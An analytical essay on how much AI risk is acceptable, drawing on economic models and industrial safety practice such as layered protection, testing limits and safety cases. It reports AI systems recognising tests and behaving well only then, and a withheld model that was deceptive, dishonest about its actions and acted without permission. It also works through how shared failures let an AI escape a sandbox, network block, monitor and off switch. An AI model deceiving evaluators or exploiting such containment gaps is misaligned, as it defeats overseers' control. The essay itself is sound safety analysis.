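*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times average annual consumption per person. Under the model, people should use the AI until that multiple rises to ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

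How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If it loses value slowly, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer, at a one in three risk of extinction. If it loses value faster, so that well-being has an upper limit, they should stop after 4.5 years, 57 per cent richer and at a 4 per cent risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

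Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction, and the table shows the highest such risk worth accepting. His parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and economists often put it at 2 or more.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
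| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk. Longer lives are worth far more risk, because people are then trading one risk of death for another. So most of the case for accepting high risk depends on whether AI would greatly extend life, which nobody knows.

A designer could use one of these cut-offs as a risk threshold. With p and b both at 0.1, two layers leave a risk of 1.8 per cent, which just passes the strictest cut-off in the table. If each layer failed half the time instead, shared failures alone would leave a risk of 5 per cent, so no number of layers would bring it down to 4.9 per cent.

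Jones's model leaves out two considerations that would probably make people more cautious. It treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and many people would disagree. It also leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model, along with growth from sources other than AI. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risk, because people then lose less by giving up AI.

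### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper takes AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His baseline case assumes a one-time, 1 per cent risk that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's national income would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at 10 million dollars, about the figure US government agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations.

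On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The share is this high because avoiding a 1 per cent chance of losing a life valued at 10 million dollars is worth 100,000 dollars, which is more than US income per person, about 85,000 dollars. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

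| Change in assumptions | Best spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| People value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, or about 6,900 dollars per American per year. In a third of the simulations, however, it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

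Whether money can reduce the risk matters as much as the size of the risk, and is harder to estimate. Jones's result supports a large budget but doesn't show how to spend it.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They reject the argument that governments should act for the sake of all future generations, because it would demand sacrifices from people alive now that are too extreme for a democracy to adopt as policy.

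### The price of waiting

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom counts the lives lost to delay as a harm. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die without a great medical advance. He considers only people who already exist and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

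If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching now raises life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97 per cent. That limit assumes superintelligence would greatly lengthen lives. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

A more realistic choice is when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

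(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table combines his delays, as given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the risk at which this expression says to stop waiting.

| Risk removed each year | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Stop waiting when risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
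| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

The last column shows how the acceptable risk depends on the pace of safety work. If that work is slow, the best choice in the model is to launch at a very high risk, because most people alive would die before the risk fell much further. Faster safety work shortens the wait and also lowers the risk that people should be prepared to accept, from 19 per cent to about 3 per cent when the yearly improvement rises from 10 per cent to 50 per cent.

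Bostrom then treats development and launch separately. He expects safety work to speed up once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can study it and use its help. Progress would then slow as researchers solved the easier problems. For many starting points, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. That pause would be the hardest test of containment, since developers would be experimenting on a superintelligence they had reason to think unsafe.

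Waiting would harm some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Younger and more comfortable people can more easily wait for better odds. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours launching sooner.

How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on whose lives count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the danger of other catastrophes in the meantime, rather than against everyday deaths. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because someone who had been waiting for better odds might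 decide that they were now good enough.

In online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't claim its focus on existing people was correct. Counting future generations would favour longer delays, since they would lose everything through extinction but little through a delay. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This reading is only partly fair, because in the paper Bostrom also recommends a pause before release and says that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

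### Limits, prohibition or speed

OpenAI's November essay proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human capabilities. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. At the first capability threshold, developers would mostly have to show that people can still monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models improve.

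A limit on the gap would make it easier for every other safeguard to work, and the cost would fall on all developers alike if they all complied. The teams in the race model need this kind of agreement. OpenAI has published its own models' progress as a first step towards a shared measure. In the race model, publishing capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but that model has no enforceable agreements, and a limit on the gap would be hard to enforce if people couldn't see the gap.

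OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. Perplexity alone is a doubtful basis for a limit, because scores are comparable only if developers test on the same text, and a model can gain abilities in the later stages of training without getting better at predicting text. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

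Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, thinks no such standard would be enough. In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, he argued for an international prohibition because he sees no technical way to keep control of AI vastly more capable than people. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also want a global ban. In terms of the expected-cost rule, they think the remaining risk would be close to certainty however many layers people added, so no likely benefit could justify it.

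Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on a large, visible industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Countries in the agreement could respond to violations with sanctions, export controls and intelligence work. He warns that enforcement may stop working within a few years if better algorithms and chips let people build superintelligence with far less equipment.

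Miotti compares a ban on superintelligence to the control of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because several countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty, and deterrence has helped keep them from being used. If Miotti is right about the danger, one successful violation of the ban could lead to disaster.

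Bostrom lists ways a pause or ban could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If computer hardware kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively once the ban ended. A badly timed pause could make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. Strict global enforcement might avoid some of these problems, but it could lead towards a totalitarian system or a ban that never ended.

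He is more favourable to a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But leads are short, a few months at most when he was writing. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. Miotti's ban would need much the same inspections, so governments could begin building an inspection system before settling how long any halt should last.

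## Deciding how many safeguards are enough

Limits and bans would settle how capable a system people may build. For any system they do build, somebody still has to decide when it has enough protection. Engineers in dangerous industries don't start by choosing a number of safeguards. They start with a harm, and the number follows from a series of steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Set a risk threshold for it.
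3. List the ways the harm could happen.
4. Assign safeguards to each of those ways.
5. Estimate the risk that remains.
6. Approve the system, add protection, or stop.

AI companies have named harms and listed some of the ways they could happen. They have done much less to set thresholds or estimate the remaining risk, and without those two steps nobody can say that a set of safeguards is enough.

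### The harm and the threshold

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts any single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or to a billion dollars of damage as severe harm. The company's older *Preparedness Framework* set the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Either definition would work for the first step. But OpenAI promises only to keep the risk of severe harm within "acceptable levels", and doesn't give a probability.

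*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. It found that none paired a size of harm with the probability of it that the company would accept, and none described a process for choosing that probability.

Regulators in other industries do publish figures. The table includes the two US limits that Engels and colleagues cited, and one European and one British figure.

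| Official figure | Harm it limits | Highest accepted rate | Chance over a year of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, aircraft | A fatality | 1 in 100,000 per hour | About 1 in 12 |
| European, large aeroplanes | One particular catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | About 1 in 114,000 |
| US, nuclear reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 |
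| UK, industrial accidents | 50 or more deaths in one event | 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 5,000 |

These figures differ partly because they limit different things. A reactor can suffer core damage without anyone dying, because other barriers surround the core. The European figure is very low because it covers only one kind of failure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those accidents caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. It therefore set a target of one serious accident per ten million flight hours from all system faults combined. The agency then assumed, by its own account arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of that target.

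The British figure, from the Health and Safety Executive, fits OpenAI's definition almost exactly, since both start at about 50 deaths. Using it would give OpenAI a threshold of one in 5,000 per year. Adopting a threshold for extinction would be much harder. If the acceptable rate fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed eight billion people would have to be rarer than one in 800 billion per year. But under the more cautious versions of Jones's growth model, a one-time extinction risk of about 2 to 5 per cent would be acceptable in return for much faster growth.

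The two answers differ by a factor of more than ten billion, mainly because they treat benefits differently. The British limit applies almost regardless of what the operator gains, while Jones weighs the danger against everyone's gains. Choosing between them is a political decision that better engineering wouldn't settle.

Some industries avoid depending on a single figure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends a principle from British safety law, under which an operator must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The principle is stricter than the expected-cost rule, under which a designer stops adding layers as soon as the next one costs more than it saves.

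Feakins and colleagues offer the principle as a way to avoid infinite estimates of risk. The harm from destroying humanity looks infinite, and multiplying it by even a negligible probability still gives infinity. But the principle has the same problem, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss. An operator could use it only after someone had put a finite value on human survival or decided that some reductions in risk were impractical.

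Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which mark how capable a model may become before it needs more protection. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of 12. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but needs a risk threshold to decide when to stop adding them.

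### Which safeguards count

Chemical plants and refineries use layer of protection analysis to decide whether they have enough protection against a particular accident. Analysts estimate how often something could start the accident, then give credit for each layer that would stop it. A layer earns credit only if it can stop the accident by itself, doesn't depend on whatever started the accident or on any other credited layer, and can be audited. Analysts typically credit a layer with making the accident ten times less frequent.

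Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer adopts the British threshold of one in 5,000 per year and lists three ways a system could cause a disaster: escaping through the network, persuading an employee to release it, or giving people a harmful design to build. If the developer splits the threshold equally, each route is allowed a risk of one in 15,000 per year. Suppose also that the system tries the network route ten times a year and that any escape would lead to disaster.

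The developer has five safeguards on that route, and each fails one time in ten. They are a sandbox (a closed computing environment), a network block, a monitoring program, a reviewer who reads the monitor's alerts, and an off switch that the reviewer controls. If the developer gave all five full credit, it would estimate that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, which is a risk of one in 10,000 per year. It would then conclude that one more safeguard was enough.

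The rule used in chemical plants gives a much lower count. If one administrator's account controls the sandbox and the network block, an intruder who takes over the account defeats both, so together they count as one layer. The monitor, the reviewer and the switch must all work to stop an attempt, so they also count as one layer, which fails about 27 times in a hundred. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.1 × 0.27, or nearly 3 per cent, and the developer should expect an escape about every four years.

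To meet the threshold with those two layers, the developer would have to train the system so well that it tried to escape only about once in 400 years. More realistically, the developer would put the sandbox and the network block under separate control, add layers that don't depend on the existing ones, and also try to reduce the number of attempts.

As a system becomes more capable, its developer can no longer count on some layers. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by the risk that people lose control of them. In the highest, which it calls exploratory, a model outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects, and people can't rely on monitoring to detect whether it is evading control. At that tier, the developer in the example would lose the whole layer that starts with the monitor. With only the sandbox and network block left, the developer should expect an escape every year.

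Some industries also grade how reliable each safeguard has to be. Engineers assess a risk, then assign the safeguard against it a safety integrity level, which limits how often the safeguard may fail. Feakins and colleagues think AI might benefit from an equivalent, although they acknowledge long-standing doubts about these levels. They see a possible start in the levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use, but those mostly describe how dangerous a model is. To use an equivalent, AI developers would need to measure how often their safeguards fail.

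### What testing can show

Very small failure rates are beyond what people can show by testing.

If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, a tester asks which p would give a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e^(−pN), so pN is close to ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95 per cent confident that

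p is at most about 3 / N

Showing a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 million.

Showing by flight testing that an aeroplane meets the European figure of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours of flying without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to do this, so manufacturers instead combine test results for individual parts with an analysis of how the parts could fail together.

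The number of trials is less of a problem for AI, because a developer can run many copies at once. A system that does a million tasks a day would complete three million in three days. But a short record without failures is weak evidence about a much longer period. In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about a half. By their formula, three days without a failure would give the system less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through the next year without one.

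The trials also have to resemble real use, and the testers have to notice every failure. If they miss nine failures in ten, three million trials with no observed failures show only that the failure rate is below about one in 100,000. This limit is serious for a superintelligence because testers might not be able to tell a harmful plan or design from a good one.

A more fundamental problem is that a system might behave differently when it recognises a test, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly do recognise tests. Suppose a dangerous system recognises 99 tests in a hundred and behaves well whenever it does. Only the remaining 1% of tests provide evidence about real use, so three million trials without a failure provide only as much evidence as 30,000, and the failure rate could be as high as one in 10,000. If the system recognises every test, a clean record of any length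 is no evidence that it is safe.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise, but they can't make tests for the worst harms fully realistic. A realistic test of whether a superintelligence would take over a power grid would have to give it a real chance to do so, and if it failed the test, it would take over the grid. A safe test can't give it that chance, and a superintelligence might well notice the difference.

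### Safety cases

People in most dangerous industries deal with the limits of testing by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and report that by 2014 three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one in a particular graphical notation. The notation shows a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which part of the argument is weakest.

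A safety case still requires a risk threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for AI have so far relied on three kinds of argument: that a model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has them, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. The first is the easiest to test, but nobody could make it about a superintelligence. That leaves the other two, which depend on containing the system and on its having good goals.

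Feakins and colleagues, who work on the safety of industrial systems and on law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. Their main complaint is that most of the AI work they reviewed justifies releasing a finished model, whereas in other industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as firing birds at the propellers, are only one part of the argument. By the same reasoning, a developer hasn't made a safety case if it only examines a finished model and finds nothing wrong.

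Feakins and colleagues also object that some AI researchers want to turn arguments from safety cases into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that safety cases are meant to provide. They criticize one published example that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no new risk of cyberattack but never argues why that evidence is sufficient. They warn, too, of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision the company has already made.

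The complaint about timing seems right, and it matters more for a superintelligence, because tests of the finished system would be the least reliable evidence. But an engine maker understands each part because engineers designed it, whereas AI developers design a model's training and don't choose most of what the model learns from it. A record of careful decisions throughout development would therefore show less about an AI model than about an engine.

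The alternative that Feakins and colleagues sketch also has a gap. In their example, a model has learned about biological and chemical weapons from its training data. The developer first uses RLHF to make it refuse dangerous requests. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Both methods adjust the same model late in its training, so a condition that defeats one could easily defeat the other, as Dung and Mai found with similar techniques. Under the rule used in chemical plants, the second safeguard might earn little or no credit. A safety case that relies on several safeguards would need a separate argument, with its own evidence, that they don't fail together.

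### How well companies show that their safeguards work

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how far the 12 company policies are from this standard by scoring them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25 per cent on one it covers partly and with little detail, and 50 per cent on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps. Three criteria concern proof that safeguards are good enough for the purpose the company set them.

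| Proof that the safeguards suffice | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures against theft or escape of the model | Amazon, 50% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 25%; the other eight 10% or less |
| Safeguards against misuse | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, 25% | The other six lower |
| Protection against loss of control | OpenAI, 50% | The other eleven 10% or less |

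Amazon scored 50 per cent because it uses mathematical proofs to check some of its security. OpenAI's 50 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the company had described what its protections should achieve, such as preventing a model from carrying out tasks autonomously, but had offered no evidence that they achieved it. Loss of control is the most important row for a superintelligence and also the weakest.

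None of the companies set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round them. Across all 65 criteria, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which is much higher than any company scored but still far below the standard.

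Stelling and colleagues scored only what the policies promise, and a company might do more or less than that. They judged whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was good, and some of the scoring was subjective. SaferAI had also helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. These weaknesses could change the ranking, but they would hardly explain why nearly all the scores for proof are so low.

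### Estimates without a model

When nobody can measure a risk or derive it from a model, people fall back on expert opinion. In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than a lone citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest path, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

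Christiano also said that no quantitative model can produce such a number, and that no comparable past events could show whether the chance is 10 per cent or 50 per cent. Any figure, including his own, is a subjective opinion.

Others have given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical forecaster with a strong record put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, and the typical AI expert put it at about 3 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Christiano's, because extinction is a narrower event than a takeover and the forecasters took account of the precautions they expected people to take. They also made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, so they hadn't seen AI agents escape from tests.

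Even so, the disagreement makes little difference to the number of safeguards needed if they fail independently. Suppose one designer thinks an unprotected system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks 0.4 per cent. Both want to reduce the risk to below one in a million, using layers that each stop nine disasters in ten. If the layers are independent, the pessimist needs six and the optimist four. But if one in ten of each layer's failures disables every layer at once, neither can reach the target, because the pessimist's risk never falls below about one in 200 and the optimist's never falls below about one in 25,000. They would learn more from studying how safeguards fail together than from settling who was right about the starting risk.

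### Approve, add protection or stop

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, something like a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

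Under OpenAI's proposal, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would avoid rewarding a model for cheating, attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the new model, and keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents did. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if the figure passed a set limit. This check addresses the most serious weakness of testing, but only as far as developers can detect the recognition. It might miss a model that recognised a test without showing it in its reasoning.

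Several senior managers would make the decision, each with a veto. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists a head or vice-president of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist among them. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

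The vetoes work as barriers because an unsafe run goes ahead only if every reviewer misses the problem. If three reviewers each missed a fatal flaw one time in ten, independently, one flawed run in a thousand would get through. But they would all read the same document and work for the same company, under the same pressure to keep up with competitors. If all three shared a tenth of their mistakes, about one flawed run in 93 would get through. A reviewer from outside the company who had seen different evidence would probably add more protection than another executive.

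The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company or by the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes those stages. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches the public. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. During research, the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important. The company would therefore need much stronger evidence that the model's goals are good by the time it loosens containment.

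OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. This is a good test of whether the systems would contain those models. It shows less about the next model, which will probably be more capable, and very little about a superintelligence.

The clearest recent decision to stop came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. By her account, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

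OpenAI could make this decision without estimating the probability of disaster, because the new model did worse than the old one on the same tests. Comparing each model with the previous one is practical while models are weak enough to test. It is less useful for a superintelligence, which could do far more damage at the same rate of misbehaviour. A series of models that each passed the comparison could therefore become steadily more dangerous.

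Most companies have also promised to stop in some circumstances. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 policies, and for halting development in eight. Many of these promises are weak. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50 per cent for a clear commitment to pause, and eight got 25 per cent or less. xAI, for example, said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Under a policy it has since replaced, Anthropic might have lowered its safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous system without them. A threshold that depends on what competitors do can't establish how many safeguards are enough, because in a race every company could lower its standards in turn.

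### Who decides

The company that builds a system currently makes nearly all of these decisions. It defines the harm, chooses the threshold, picks the safeguards and judges whether they are enough. Feakins and colleagues think regulators, users and developers all have a part in deciding how much risk to tolerate.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff, can review decisions about safeguards, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Christiano sits on that committee, although he wasn't speaking for the board in his lectures. At least one committee member therefore thinks that the fastest path carries about an even chance of disaster. Whether that makes the company more careful depends on how far the committee uses its powers, which include reversing a decision by the company's leaders.

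Outside auditors could check a safety case without sharing the company's commercial interest in approving it. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised a yearly outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. No company promised in those policies to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. A shared standard would make it harder for companies to undercut one another, but they would still be setting it themselves.

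Laws have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to a million dollars per violation. This encourages companies to keep their promises but also to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to violate. A legislature could remove the incentive to be vague by setting a risk threshold itself, as regulators do for aircraft and reactors.

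InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders argued in their November essay that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The essay left open how anyone would enforce such limits and what role governments would have.

People don't need to understand how a model works to debate how many deaths, at what probability, they would accept in return for its benefits. Estimating the risk that remains after safeguards takes technical skill and access to the system, so the company would have to do much of that work, and outsiders would have to be able to check it. If neither could show that the risk was below the public's threshold, the company would have to add safeguards or stop.
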